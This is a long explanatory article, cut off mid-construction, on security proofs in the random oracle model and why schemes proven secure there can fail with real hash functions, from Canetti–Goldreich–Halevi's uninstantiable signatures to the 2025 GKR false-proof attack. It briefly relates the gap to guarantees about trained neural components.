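# Random-oracle proofs and their failure with real hash functions: what they imply for formal guarantees about learned components

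## What does a proof in the random oracle model establish?

The random oracle model is a setting for security proofs in cryptography. Cryptographers model a hash function as a perfectly random function that every party, including attackers, can query but nobody can look inside. After proving a scheme secure in this model, they deploy it with an ordinary hash function whose code anyone can download. Much of the cryptography in daily use rests on proofs of this kind. These proofs are theorems about schemes that use a perfectly random function, which no computer contains, so it takes some care to state what they leave open about the software people run.

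### Hash functions, adversaries and reductions

A hash function is an algorithm that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a US federal standard, returns 256 bits whether the input is a password or a feature film. NIST, the US standards institute, lists on its *Hash Functions* page three things that should be infeasible with an approved function: finding two different inputs with the same hash (collision resistance), finding an input that produces a randomly chosen hash (preimage resistance), and finding a second input with the same hash as a given one (second-preimage resistance). Protocol designers often also want the output to look random in whatever respect their protocol depends on. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) observed that no formal definition captured most of the good properties that a function like MD5, then in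 wide use, seemed to have, and they were not sure that anyone could find one.

In cryptography, security is always defined against an adversary, which is any algorithm, known or unknown, that runs within stated limits and tries to win a game that defines a break. In one such game, the adversary wins by forging a signature. The usual limit is polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter k, such as the key length. A scheme is secure if every adversary within the limit wins with negligible probability. A function ε(k) is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/k^c once k is large enough. For example, 2^-k is negligible, but 1/k^10 is not.

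Nobody can test every algorithm that might break a scheme, so most security proofs are reductions. *What is the Random Oracle Model and why should you care?* (Green, 2011) describes how they work. The prover assumes that some mathematical problem X is hard, writes an algorithm that solves X but lacks one subroutine, and shows that any algorithm that breaks the scheme could serve as that subroutine. If X is hard, then no such breaker exists. The solver has to use the breaker as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, because the proof must cover every possible breaker, including one whose code no human could understand.

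### The model and the two-step method

Ideally, a hash function would be a random function. To pick one from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings, one could flip 256 coins for each of the 2^256 possible inputs and write the results in a table, but the table would hold 2^264 bits, far too many to store. The random oracle model lets all parties query such a function without storing the table. A random oracle is an imaginary public function drawn uniformly from all functions with the right input and output lengths. Honest users and adversaries can access it only by sending inputs and receiving outputs. In proofs, it helps to think of the table as filled in on demand, with a fresh random string for each new input and the same string as before for a repeated input. The adversary's chance of winning is averaged over the choice of function and everyone's coin flips. Proofs in the standard model use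 no idealised object, and the adversary sees the code of every public function.

Bellare and Rogaway credit Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir with the first explicit use of a public random oracle, in the 1980s, and they turned the idea into a general method. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) describes the method in two steps. The designer first builds a system in which all parties query a random function, and proves that system secure. The designer then replaces the random function with a good hash function and gives its description to everyone, including the adversary. This replacement is called instantiation. In the careful version, a public random seed picks the hash function from a function family, which is a set of efficiently computable functions.

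When Bellare and Rogaway introduced the method, they stressed that every claim of provable security applied only within the model. They called the second step, replacing the random oracle with a real hash function, "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They pointed out that a real hash function has a short description, so it cannot really be like a random function. They also required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function later used in it, but chose not to formalise that notion.

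Not every hash function is a suitable replacement for a random oracle. With MD5, for any x there is a y such that anyone who knows only the length and hash of x can compute the hash of x followed by y and then any z. Suppose two people share a secret key and authenticate each message with a tag, computed by hashing the key followed by the message. This is safe with a random oracle, because the hash of a longer string is a fresh random value. With MD5, an eavesdropper who has seen one valid tag can produce a tag for an extended message. Bellare and Rogaway suggested remedies such as truncating the output or restricting the input length, and called their own worked example of an instantiation "purely heuristic".

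### A commitment, worked in full

A commitment scheme works like a digital sealed envelope. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, motivates it with two students who want to flip a coin over a chat service. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces a bit, Alice opens her commitment, and the result is the exclusive-or of the two bits. Bob must learn nothing about Alice's bit from the unopened commitment (hiding), and Alice must be unable to open it to two different values (binding).

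Alice can use a hash function H to commit to a message m. She picks a random 256-bit string r and publishes c = H(r, m). To open the commitment, she reveals r and m, and Bob recomputes the hash and checks that it equals c.

Take binding first, with H a random oracle that returns 256 bits. To cheat, Alice needs two inputs (r, m) and (r′, m′), with m and m′ different, that have the same hash. Let q be the total number of distinct queries, including the two that Bob makes when he checks the openings. When the i-th query goes in, its answer is a fresh random string, so it matches one of the i − 1 earlier answers with probability at most (i − 1)/2^256. Adding these up over all q queries gives

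Pr[Alice can open c in two ways] ≤ q(q − 1)/2 · 2^-256 < q²/2^257.

For q = 2^80 the bound is 2^160/2^257 = 2^-97, or about one in 10^29. A million machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, would need some 38 years to make that many queries. (Rotem's own bound, (q² + 1)/2^256 for an output of this length, is looser by a factor of about two.)

To break hiding, Bob has to guess r. Suppose he knows that m is one of two messages. Unless he queries an input that contains the right r, c is statistically independent of which message Alice chose. Rotem shows that Bob finds r within q queries with probability at most q/(2^256 − q), which is about 2^-176 for q = 2^80.

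Neither argument relies on any problem being hard. Both limit the number of queries but not computing time, which Bellare and Rogaway noted is true of results in the model generally. They added that computing time has to be limited anyway once a hash function replaces the oracle. If the commitment uses SHA-256, for example, collisions exist because the function has far more inputs than outputs, and an adversary with unlimited time will find one.

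The 2^-97 figure no longer applies once SHA-256 replaces the oracle. Some short program prints a SHA-256 collision, and binding depends on nobody knowing which program does. The evidence that nobody knows comes from attempts to find collisions. In June 2026, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a collision attack on SHA-256 reduced from 64 steps to 38. The attack takes about 2^104 operations, compared with about 2^128 for brute force. At 36 steps, the attack takes about 2^58 operations, which is within practical reach. The method gave no effective attack on SHA-256 at 39 steps. Such evidence should be dated because new results can change it. By December, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), researchers at the two companies had found the cryptographic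 weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency, though NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

Hiding needs separate evidence, because a collision-resistant hash function doesn't have to hide its input. If we append the first bit of m to the output of SHA-256, collisions are no easier to find, but every commitment reveals that bit. A random oracle provides both properties, but a real function may have only one.

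### Proofs in which the reduction plays the oracle

Rotem calls the commitment proof a "very mild use" of the model. Green's example, RSA signatures, relies on the model much more heavily. The public key consists of an exponent e and a number N, which is the product of two secret primes. The RSA assumption is that, given N, e and a random M, nobody can feasibly find an S such that S^e leaves remainder M on division by N. A signature on a message is a number s with s^e = H(message) mod N, which the holder of the secret key can easily compute.

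Suppose some algorithm A forges signatures. The reduction runs A and impersonates the oracle. Each time A submits a message for hashing, the reduction picks a random r, writes it down, and returns M · r^e mod N. Since r is random, the answer looks random too, and A has no way of noticing. When A eventually outputs a forgery s′ on one of these messages, s′^e equals M · r^e, so s′ divided by r is the S that was supposed to be infeasible to find. (A real forger may also ask to see signatures on messages of its choice. The reduction can oblige wherever it returned plain r^e as the hash, because r is then a valid signature.)

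The reduction reads the adversary A's hash queries and makes up the answers. It can do neither when the attacker runs SHA-256 on a private machine. In Green's account, the argument no longer covers every adversary, only those that let someone else compute their hashes.

The same issue arises in interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true and the verifier tests the prover with random challenges. Soundness guarantees that the verifier accepts a false statement only with tiny probability. In a typical protocol, the prover sends some commitments, the verifier flips a coin, and the prover opens the commitments the coin selects. If the statement is false, the prover can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so a cheating prover survives n parallel rounds with probability 2^-n. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the interaction by having the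 prover compute the challenges as a hash of the commitments. If the hash is a random oracle, each new set of commitments gives the prover another attempt with the same 2^-n chance of success. Bellare and Rogaway therefore bound the success probability of a cheating prover who makes T queries by T · 2^-n, which is 2^-88 for 128 rounds and 2^40 queries.

Many such protocols should also be zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 19*, proves this by first writing a fake conversation with commitments a and challenges e, then setting H(a) = e. She warns that soundness and zero knowledge are both at risk once an explicit hash function replaces the oracle.

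### What is left when the code is public

| What the proofs relied on | Where | Once f's code is public |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh random answer to each new query | All of them | Gone: the code fixes every output in advance |
| An adversary that can only query | All of them | Gone: the adversary can analyse the code and look for shortcuts |
| A reduction that sees the queries | RSA signatures | Gone: the adversary computes f internally |
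| A reduction that sets the answers | RSA signatures, zero knowledge | Gone for a fixed f: the adversary can check any answer |
| The same answer to the same input, for everyone | All of them | Remains |

A public seed can partly restore the fourth item. Kalai describes a family of functions in which part of the seed is a random string that the function adds to its output. A reduction that picks the seed can therefore force one answer of its choice, but it cannot force answers throughout the way the RSA proof does.

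The definition averages over all functions from 256 bits to 256 bits. There are 2^(2^264) of these, and fewer than 2^(2^24) have a program that fits in a megabyte. A bound such as 2^-97 on the average can therefore hold even if the scheme fails completely with every function that anyone could ship. The theorem does exclude an attack that works on functions in general, so an attacker who breaks the deployed scheme must be exploiting something about the particular function, if only the fact that it has a short program. Rotem concludes that, in practice, one can then swap in a better hash function. That is often right, but it isn't guaranteed, because Canetti and colleagues constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real function family.

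Bellare and Rogaway argued that a designer who uses the random oracle method knows the protocol is secure "to the extent that h instantiates a random oracle", which they thought worth far more than knowing only that nobody had yet found an attack. The comparison still seems fair, but it gives no way to measure that extent. More than thirty years later, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) describes security in practical uses of the transform as "merely assumed to carry over".

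### S with O, S with f

The pattern applies beyond hashing. A system S uses an ideal object O, and a theorem guarantees that every adversary making at most q queries to O succeeds against S with probability at most some small ε(q). The deployed system replaces O with f, something concrete that a computer can run, and the adversary may have its code. Extending the guarantee to the deployed system requires a further claim that, in this system, replacing O with f gives an adversary almost no extra advantage. For the hash commitment, this means that SHA-256 binds and hides well enough, and the evidence for that comes from cryptanalysis, not from the theorem.

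The concrete f may also be a trained neural network that replaces an ideal such as a faultless judge. The further claim must then be made about a function whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification.

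## Why can a scheme be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function?

In 1998, Canetti and colleagues built an uninstantiable signature scheme, meaning one that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real function family. Roughly, the signer gives its secret key to anyone who can prove that the oracle isn't random. Nobody can do this when the oracle is random, but when a real hash function replaces it, anyone can do it using the function's code, which is public. The attack doesn't depend on any weakness in the hash function.

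### Why one fixed function fails

Suppose a designer has chosen a function f, say SHA-256, to replace the random oracle. Canetti and colleagues describe a system in which an honest party holds a secret. On receiving a message m, this party queries the oracle on m and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(m). A random oracle's answer equals f(m) with probability 2^-256, so an adversary who sends q messages learns the secret with probability at most q/2^256. If f replaces the oracle, the answer always equals f(m), and the adversary learns the secret with the first message.

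So no single function can replace the oracle in every system. But the trick works only because the system's author knew f in advance and built its code into the system. If the designer draws the function at random after the system is complete, the author can't do this.

For this reason, a public random seed picks the function from a family. For each security parameter k, the family contains one function f_s for every k-bit seed s, and a single polynomial-time algorithm computes f_s(x) from s and x. In a signature scheme, s becomes part of the public key.

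### Evasive relations and correlation intractability

Collision resistance is a more promising model than pseudorandomness for what a good family should guarantee. Pseudorandomness is the usual standard for functions with a secret key, but it is no use here, because anyone who knows s can compute f_s(x) and see that the output isn't random. Collision resistance concerns one particular relation between outputs, equality. Canetti and colleagues extended the requirement to every relation that is hard to satisfy with a random oracle, though they only needed relations between one input and its output.

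Such a relation R is a set of pairs (x, y). It is evasive if every polynomial-time algorithm with access to a random oracle O has only a negligible chance of finding an x for which (x, O(x)) is in R. For example, the relation "y consists entirely of zeros" is evasive. The relation "y begins with a zero" is not, since about half of all inputs satisfy it. If R pairs each x with at most a fraction ε of the possible outputs, then q queries find a suitable x with probability at most about qε, so R is evasive whenever ε is negligible.

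A family is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation R and every polynomial-time algorithm M,

Pr[M, given a random seed s, outputs an x with (x, f_s(x)) in R] is negligible.

This requirement looks modest. The Fiat–Shamir transform, for instance, seems to rely on something similar, because a cheating prover looks for a commitment whose hash is the challenge the prover has prepared for.

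Yet no function family is correlation intractable. The proof takes any family F and pairs each seed with the output of that seed's own function on the seed itself:

R_F = {(s, f_s(s)) : s is a seed}.

Here is a toy family with two-bit seeds, inputs and outputs. Each row lists one function, and R_F consists of the four pairs on the diagonal, in bold.

| Seed | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
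|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **10** | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 11 | **00** | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 00 | 10 | **01** | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 11 | 10 | **10** |

The adversary only has to copy the public seed and submit it as the input. If the seed is 10, the output is 01, and (10, 01) is in the relation. Every row has an entry on the diagonal, so the attack works for every seed with probability 1.

For each input x, only one output y satisfies the relation R_F. If a random oracle's outputs have 256 bits, each query satisfies R_F with probability at most 2^-256, and at least one of 2^80 queries does so with probability at most about 2^-176. So R_F is evasive, and F fails the definition. (If seeds also have 256 bits, a random oracle satisfies the relation for at least one of the 2^256 seeds with probability of about 63%, but evasiveness requires only that nobody can find such a seed.) The relation is also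 easy to check, since anyone can compute f_x(x) and compare it with y, so F still fails if the definition is weakened to cover only relations that are easy to check.

### A signature scheme that fails with one family

To turn this into a broken scheme, Canetti and colleagues start from any signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle. Such schemes exist without further assumptions, because a random oracle is hard to invert and one-way functions are enough to build signatures.

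They then add a check. Before signing a message m, the signer queries O(m) and tests whether (m, O(m)) is in R_F. If it is, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise, the signer signs as before. The verifier makes the same test and accepts any signature on a message that passes.

When the family F replaces the oracle, the adversary can present the public seed s as a message with an empty signature, and the verifier will accept it. The standard definition of security also allows the adversary to request a signature on s, and an adversary who does so receives the secret key.

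With a random oracle, the scheme remains secure after the check is added. Suppose an adversary forges signatures in the modified scheme with probability ε, and let δ be the probability that it produces a message that passes the check. Unless it produces such a message, the modified scheme behaves like the original, so the same adversary forges signatures in the original with probability at least ε − δ. To bound δ, consider a procedure that generates a key pair, runs both the signer and the adversary, and outputs one of the adversary's q messages at random. Its output satisfies the relation R_F with probability at least δ/q. Since R_F is evasive, δ must be negligible, and since the original scheme is secure, ε must be negligible too.

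This shows that for every family, some scheme is secure with a random oracle but fails with that family. A designer could still look at the scheme first and then choose a different family for it. To rule this out, Canetti and colleagues needed one scheme that fails with all families.

### One scheme against all families

The proof uses diagonalisation, which goes through an infinite list of candidates and constructs a failure for each one. The list contains every program that might compute a function family, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A timer stops each program after n^(log n) steps on an input of length n, because no single polynomial bounds the running times of all polynomial-time programs. This limit grows slightly faster than any polynomial, so every polynomial-time program finishes in time once inputs are long enough.

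The signer now reads a message as a pair ⟨i, s⟩. It runs program i with seed s on the message ⟨i, s⟩ and reveals the secret key if the result equals the oracle's answer on that message. At most one oracle answer triggers the leak for any given message, so the new relation is evasive and the earlier security argument applies unchanged.

Suppose the designer replaces the oracle with family number 17. The adversary reads s from the public key and asks for a signature on ⟨17, s⟩. The number 17 depends only on the designer's choice of family, so the attacking program can contain it from the start and doesn't have to search for it.

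The scheme's one defect is that it is too slow to count as a signature scheme. The signer has to be ready to run any program for up to n^(log n) steps, which for a 1,024-bit message means 1024^10, or 2^100. A fixed polynomial limit wouldn't work, because for any such limit some polynomial-time hash families take longer to compute, and the scheme might be secure with one of those.

### Checking a computation without running it

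Computationally sound (CS) proofs, which Silvio Micali introduced in 1994, solve the problem. A CS proof is a short string that convinces a verifier that a given program accepts a given input within t steps. The verifier's running time grows with log t rather than t, and for t = 2^100 the logarithm is only 100. Producing the proof takes time polynomial in the program's actual running time, even when t is far higher. With a random oracle, a polynomial-time cheater has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. Proofs of true statements always pass, whatever function answers the oracle queries.

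In the final scheme of Canetti and colleagues, a message has three parts, ⟨i, s, π⟩. The signer queries the oracle on ⟨i, s⟩, gets an answer y, and checks whether π is a valid CS proof that program i, with seed s, outputs y on the input ⟨i, s⟩ within the time limit. If the proof is valid, the signer outputs the secret key. These steps take polynomial time. The relation, the CS proofs and the underlying signature scheme each need an independent oracle, and the scheme derives all three from one oracle by giving each a different query prefix.

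To attack a deployed version that uses family i, the adversary computes f_s(⟨i, s⟩) and produces a CS proof of that computation, both in polynomial time. It then asks for a signature on the resulting message.

With a random oracle, an adversary could trigger the leak in two ways, both infeasible. It could find a pair ⟨i, s⟩ for which the oracle's answer equals the program's output, but this is infeasible because the relation is evasive. Or it could produce a convincing proof of a false statement, but this is infeasible because CS proofs are sound. Because the adversary can choose which false statement to try, the verifier uses a higher security parameter for longer statements so that the soundness bound covers all statements at once.

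CS proofs themselves rely on a random oracle and may become unsound when a real function replaces it. This doesn't affect the result, because soundness is needed only to prove that the scheme is secure with a random oracle. An attacker on the deployed scheme proves only true statements, and proofs of true statements always pass verification.

Canetti and colleagues also built a public-key encryption scheme along these lines. It sends certain plaintexts unencrypted and reveals the decryption key in response to certain ciphertexts. For this result, they had to assume that some encryption scheme is secure in the random oracle model. They note that the technique carries over to practically any cryptographic application. Almost any scheme with a random-oracle proof can therefore be modified into one that is just as secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function, so security in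 the model is not enough to distinguish the two.

### A program as evidence against randomness

Holenstein, Maurer and Renner later found a simpler way to prove that an oracle isn't random, and *On the Random-Oracle Methodology as Applied to Length-Restricted Signature Schemes* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 2004) uses it. The attacker sends the signer an n-bit program that supposedly predicts the oracle. The signer runs the program on the inputs 1, 2, …, 2n + k and compares the first bit of each output with the first bit of the oracle's answer. If they all match, the signer reveals the secret key.

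There are at most 2^n programs of length n, and each agrees with a random oracle on all 2n + k inputs with probability 2^-(2n + k). The probability that any program of length n passes is therefore at most 2^-(n + k). Summing over all lengths gives a probability of at most 2^-k that any program passes. With k = 128, the signer would test a 1,000-bit program on 2,128 inputs. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power can't win, because almost certainly no program passes. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the function's own code, with the seed filled in, always passes.

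The attack relies only on the deployed function having a short program, so a better hash function wouldn't help. But the simpler test requires the signer to run an unknown program, which may be slow or never halt, so the scheme still needs CS proofs or something else that keeps the signer's work short.

### What changes when inputs are short

In these attacks, the adversary submits the function's description as an input, so the function must accept inputs at least about as long as its description. Restricting f_s to inputs shorter than the seed can therefore help, but Canetti and colleagues showed that it does so only within narrow limits.

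Suppose seeds have 512 bits, inputs 384 and outputs 256. The adversary submits the first 384 bits of the seed. To define a matching relation, pair each input x with f_s(x) for every seed s that begins with x. There are 2^128 such seeds, so at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible outputs are paired with x. A random answer is one of them with probability at most 2^-128. The relation is evasive, and the adversary satisfies it every time. In general, correlation intractability is impossible if the input and output lengths together exceed the seed length by more than a logarithmic margin. (The relation may be hard to check in this case, so the weaker definition, limited to relations that are easy to check, survives unless the input is nearly as long as the seed.)

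Restricting inputs to be very short doesn't help if the adversary can use many of them. It can encode a k-bit seed as the k inputs (1, first bit), (2, second bit) and so on, each about log k bits long. The relation then contains every sequence of inputs that encodes a seed, together with the outputs of that seed's function on those inputs. If outputs have b bits, a random oracle matches any one seed's k outputs with probability 2^(-bk), so the chance that it matches any of the 2^k seeds is at most 2^(-(b − 1)k).

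The remaining possibility is a seed longer than all the relevant inputs and outputs combined. Canetti and colleagues left open whether a useful family with such a seed is correlation intractable against all evasive relations. A family whose seed lists the entire table of outputs is correlation intractable, but it is useless. Even a useful family would be fragile, because placing enough independent copies side by side creates inputs long enough to contain one copy's seed. The length restriction also doesn't fit signature schemes based on the Fiat–Shamir transform, where one public seed has to serve for a number of signatures that isn't fixed in advance.

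A hash family can be designed to resist a single evasive relation R if R is known in advance and easy to check. Canetti and colleagues report a construction by Kobbi Nissim in which the seed is a list of t random outputs, and f_s(x) is the first one that isn't paired with x in R. For 256-bit inputs and outputs and t = 384, the seed takes up 12 kilobytes. Call an output bad for x if R pairs it with x. Because R is evasive, nobody can feasibly find an input for which more than half of all outputs are bad. For any other input, the whole list is bad with probability at most 2^-384. There are at most 2^256 such inputs, so the probability that the list fails for any of them is at most 2^-128. This guarantee covers only R. Nissim also found an easily checked relation over sequences of inputs that defeats every family, including families designed with that relation in mind.

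Limiting message length doesn't prevent this failure in signature schemes either. In their 2004 paper, Canetti and colleagues built an uninstantiable scheme whose signer keeps no memory between signatures and signs only messages much shorter than its key. An attacker can't fit a whole program into one such message, so the signer runs the randomness test one step per signature. After each step, it returns the new state of the computation with an authentication tag, and the attacker stores the state and sends the relevant piece back with the next request. The tag covers the entire state through a tree of hashes, so each message carries only a small part of the state. With a random oracle, the attacker can't forge a tag and must run the test honestly, and almost certainly no program passes. With a real hash function, the attacker submits the function's code and continues the test until the signer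 reveals the key.

### Schemes that look less contrived

Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural", and no designer would write a signer that outputs its secret key. Later researchers looked for schemes that someone might plausibly have written.

Nielsen gave an example in 2002 for non-committing encryption, in which a simulator can first produce a ciphertext and later a key that opens it to any message. A key of fixed length can open a given ciphertext to only so many messages, but a simulator that controls the oracle's answers can get around this limit. Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio (2004), in *An Uninstantiable Random-Oracle-Model Scheme for a Hybrid-Encryption Problem*, considered Nielsen's scheme simple but its goal somewhat distant from what designers usually want. (They judged another early example, in which Goldwasser and Taumann used the Fiat–Shamir transform,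 to be as contrived as the original.)

Their own example, Hash ElGamal, has a practical goal. In practice, public-key encryption mostly serves to send a random session key K, which then encrypts the actual data with a faster symmetric scheme. Bellare and colleagues wanted the combination to be secure with every secure symmetric scheme. In Hash ElGamal, the receiver has a secret number x and publishes X = g^x, where g is an element of a group in which powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. The sender encrypts K as

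(g^H(K), G(X^H(K)) ⊕ K),

where G and H are random oracles and ⊕ is exclusive-or. This closely resembles published schemes and is a special case of one. It meets the goal in the random oracle model if nobody can feasibly compute g^xy from g^x and g^y.

The encryption uses no randomness apart from K, so anyone who has K and the public key can check whether a given ciphertext encrypts K. Bellare and colleagues built a symmetric scheme that uses this check. When it encrypts a message that consists of a public key and a ciphertext, it checks whether that ciphertext encrypts its own session key, and appends a 0 to its output if so and a 1 otherwise. On its own, the scheme is secure, because an adversary who doesn't know the session key can almost never produce a ciphertext that encrypts it. But in the combination, the adversary has seen an encryption of the session key. It can submit that ciphertext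 in one message and a different string in another, and the last bit shows which of the two messages the sender encrypted.

This attack fails with random oracles. The symmetric scheme would have to query G and H to make its check, but the model gives independent oracles to two schemes used together. The adversary can query G and H but can't put an oracle inside a message. When real functions replace the oracles, their seed is part of the public key, and the adversary can send it as data.

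Hash ElGamal is natural, but the symmetric scheme used to break it is contrived, as Bellare and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem gives no attack on Hash ElGamal combined with an ordinary cipher, and they had no reason to believe that the similar published schemes were uninstantiable. The result also depends on the rule about independent oracles, since a symmetric scheme with access to G and H would break the combination in the ideal model too. Even so, a designer would have seen no warning sign in the way Hash ElGamal uses its oracles.

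In 2022, *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions*, by Branco, Döttling and Dujmović, reported another example, a simple scheme for incompressible encryption that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. In incompressible encryption, an adversary who sees a large ciphertext but can keep only a somewhat smaller record of it should learn nothing about the message, even if the secret key leaks later. This goal is newer and more specialised than sending a session key, but it has a clear practical motive, which is to make mass surveillance and data theft more expensive.

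### Ideal ciphers and generic groups

The same problem affects other idealised objects. A block cipher such as AES uses a key to scramble fixed-length blocks reversibly. The ideal-cipher model replaces the cipher with an independent random permutation for each key. *The Ideal-Cipher Model, Revisited* (Black, 2006) adds a trapdoor to a hash function that is provably collision resistant in this model. The modified function reads its input as a program, a counter and a target value. It compares the program with the cipher under n different keys, where n is the program's length in bits. If all the results agree, it outputs the target value. Otherwise, it hashes normally.

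With a real cipher, anyone can submit the cipher's own code with two different counters and get a collision on any chosen value. With an ideal cipher and 128-bit blocks, the chance that some n-bit program matches the cipher under n keys is at most about 2^n · 2^-128n, or 2^-127n. Black stops the program after a fixed number of steps, enough to run any modern block cipher, so the construction doesn't need CS proofs. The function is as contrived as the original signature scheme. Black remarked that, up to then, no scheme with a random-oracle proof had broken when instantiated unless it was designed to.

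The generic group model idealises the groups used in schemes like ElGamal. In Victor Shoup's version, each group element has a random label, and an adversary can combine elements only by querying an oracle. After m queries in a group of prime order p, the adversary can recover a secret exponent only with probability on the order of m²/p. Dent (2002), in *Adapting the Weaknesses of the Random Oracle Model*, applied the argument of Canetti and colleagues to this model, replacing the hash function with the function that assigns labels. The resulting signature scheme is secure with random labels, but like theirs, it contains a contrived hidden branch, which reveals the key in every concrete group.

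Dent's trigger works only if the signer can read the labels of group elements as strings of bits. In Ueli Maurer's version of the generic group model, algorithms have only pointers to group elements, so the trigger can't work. Zhandry's 2022 paper *To Label, or Not To Label (in Generic Groups)* gives a public-key encryption scheme that is secure in both versions but insecure in every concrete group. The scheme encrypts the message bit by bit with ElGamal and leaks one additional bit. Zhandry thinks this may be less contrived than a hidden branch. The function that computes the leaked bit is contrived, but cryptographers usually let the adversary choose what leaks, so an adversary could choose that function.

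## Has the gap mattered for protocols that people use?

In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a proof protocol in commercial use, although secure with a random oracle, can be made to certify a false result whichever real hash function it uses. Earlier protocols with this defect were contrived examples, but this one was a standard design. The attacker has to choose a strange program to prove things about, and cryptographers disagree about how much that limits the danger. Around the same time, auditors found several other proof systems that accepted false statements simply because programmers had left something out of the hash.

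### The Fiat–Shamir transform

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes. In a protocol with several rounds, the prover gets each challenge by hashing the statement and all its messages so far,

c₁ = H(statement, a₁), c₂ = H(statement, a₁, a₂), …

and publishes its messages as a single proof. Anyone can recompute the hashes and make the verifier's checks later. Blockchains need this because thousands of computers have to check the same proof, and they can't all question the prover. The data that goes into the hash is the transcript.

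Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) credits David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern with proving in 1996 that the transform is secure with a random oracle. Bellare and Rogaway's bound of T · 2^-n, for a cheater who makes T queries, covers protocols with one round of challenges. With many rounds, the cheater can retry each round separately, which a live verifier wouldn't allow. Suppose a protocol has 128 sequential rounds, and a cheater survives each with probability 1/2. The cheater fools a live verifier with probability 2^-128. After the transform, a cheater who gets a bad challenge can change the latest message and hash again, so cheating takes about two hashes per round, or about 256 in total.

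The random-oracle proof therefore needs a stronger property of the interactive protocol, such as round-by-round soundness. This property requires that when the statement is false, the verifier will almost certainly reject at the start, and each challenge can change that only with some tiny probability ε. A cheater who makes T queries then succeeds with probability at most about Tε. In the 128-round example, ε is 1/2, so the bound is useless.

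Some protocols, once transformed, fail with every real hash function, as the signature scheme of Canetti and colleagues does. In 2001, Boaz Barak published a protocol in which the prover commits to a program and the verifier replies with a random n-bit string r. The prover then shows that either the statement is true or the committed program outputs r when run on the commitment. (The proof that the protocol is zero-knowledge uses the second option.) A live verifier picks r after the prover has chosen the program, so the program outputs r with probability 2^-n. But if r is a hash of the commitment, a cheating prover can commit to the hash function's own code, which outputs r, and so prove a false statement.

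In 2003, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai built an identification protocol that is secure with a live verifier but becomes an insecure signature scheme when any hash function replaces the verifier. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", and many programmers assumed that real protocols were safe.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

In the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, a prover convinces a verifier that a program produces a certain output. The program must be written as an arithmetic circuit, made of layers of additions and multiplications modulo a prime p. The verifier starts with a claim about the output layer and uses random challenges to reduce it to a claim about the layer before, repeating this until the claim is about the input.

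To compare a whole layer with a single number, the protocol turns the layer's list of values into a polynomial. For a list of two values (y₀, y₁), this is the line

ŷ(X) = y₀(1 − X) + y₁X,

which equals y₀ at X = 0 and y₁ at X = 1. Modulo 101, for example, the list (5, 9) gives the line 5 + 4X. Different lists give different lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the prover claims a wrong output and the verifier compares the two lines at a random point r, the lie goes unnoticed with probability at most 1/101. Real systems draw r from a much larger field, often with around 2^128 elements. Longer lists need polynomials with more variables, one for each doubling of the length.

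The value of a layer's polynomial at r is a sum over values in the previous layer. The verifier uses sumcheck to check this sum without adding up all the terms. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a paper on applying GKR to language models, describes sumcheck as the core mechanism for each layer. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then picks a random number. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim.

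Suppose the prover claims that the four values of f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ on zeros and ones add up to 12, when they actually add up to 11. The honest first message would be 5t + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, say 6t + 3. If the verifier picks t = 10, the prover's new claim is 63 but the true value is 53, so the prover still has a false claim to defend. The new claim would have been true only at t = 0, where the two polynomials agree. At the end, the verifier needs just one value of f.

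In most applications, part of the circuit's input is a witness w that only the prover has. The prover commits to w at the start and later opens the commitment at the one point the verifier needs. It doesn't commit to the values in the circuit's intermediate layers, which saves a lot of work. If a false claim becomes true at any step, the prover can follow the protocol honestly from there on, and the verifier will accept.

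### A circuit that computes its own challenge

In the version with hashes, the verifier's first challenge is

r = h(⟨C⟩, x, y, α),

where ⟨C⟩ is a short digest of the circuit, x the public input, y the claimed output and α the commitment to w. A cheater wants r to be a point where the polynomials of the real and claimed outputs agree. Searching for one is hopeless. Green calculates in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* that if one challenge out of 2^256 is favourable, 2^50 attempts find it with probability 2^-206. Nor can the cheater compute r first and then adapt the circuit to it, because a new circuit has a new digest, which changes r.

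Khovratovich and colleagues got around this by letting the circuit compute r itself. Their circuit C* has no public input. It treats its witness w as the digest of a circuit, and works in three steps:

1. Compute α, the commitment to w.
2. Compute γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).
3. Output (γ, γ − 1).

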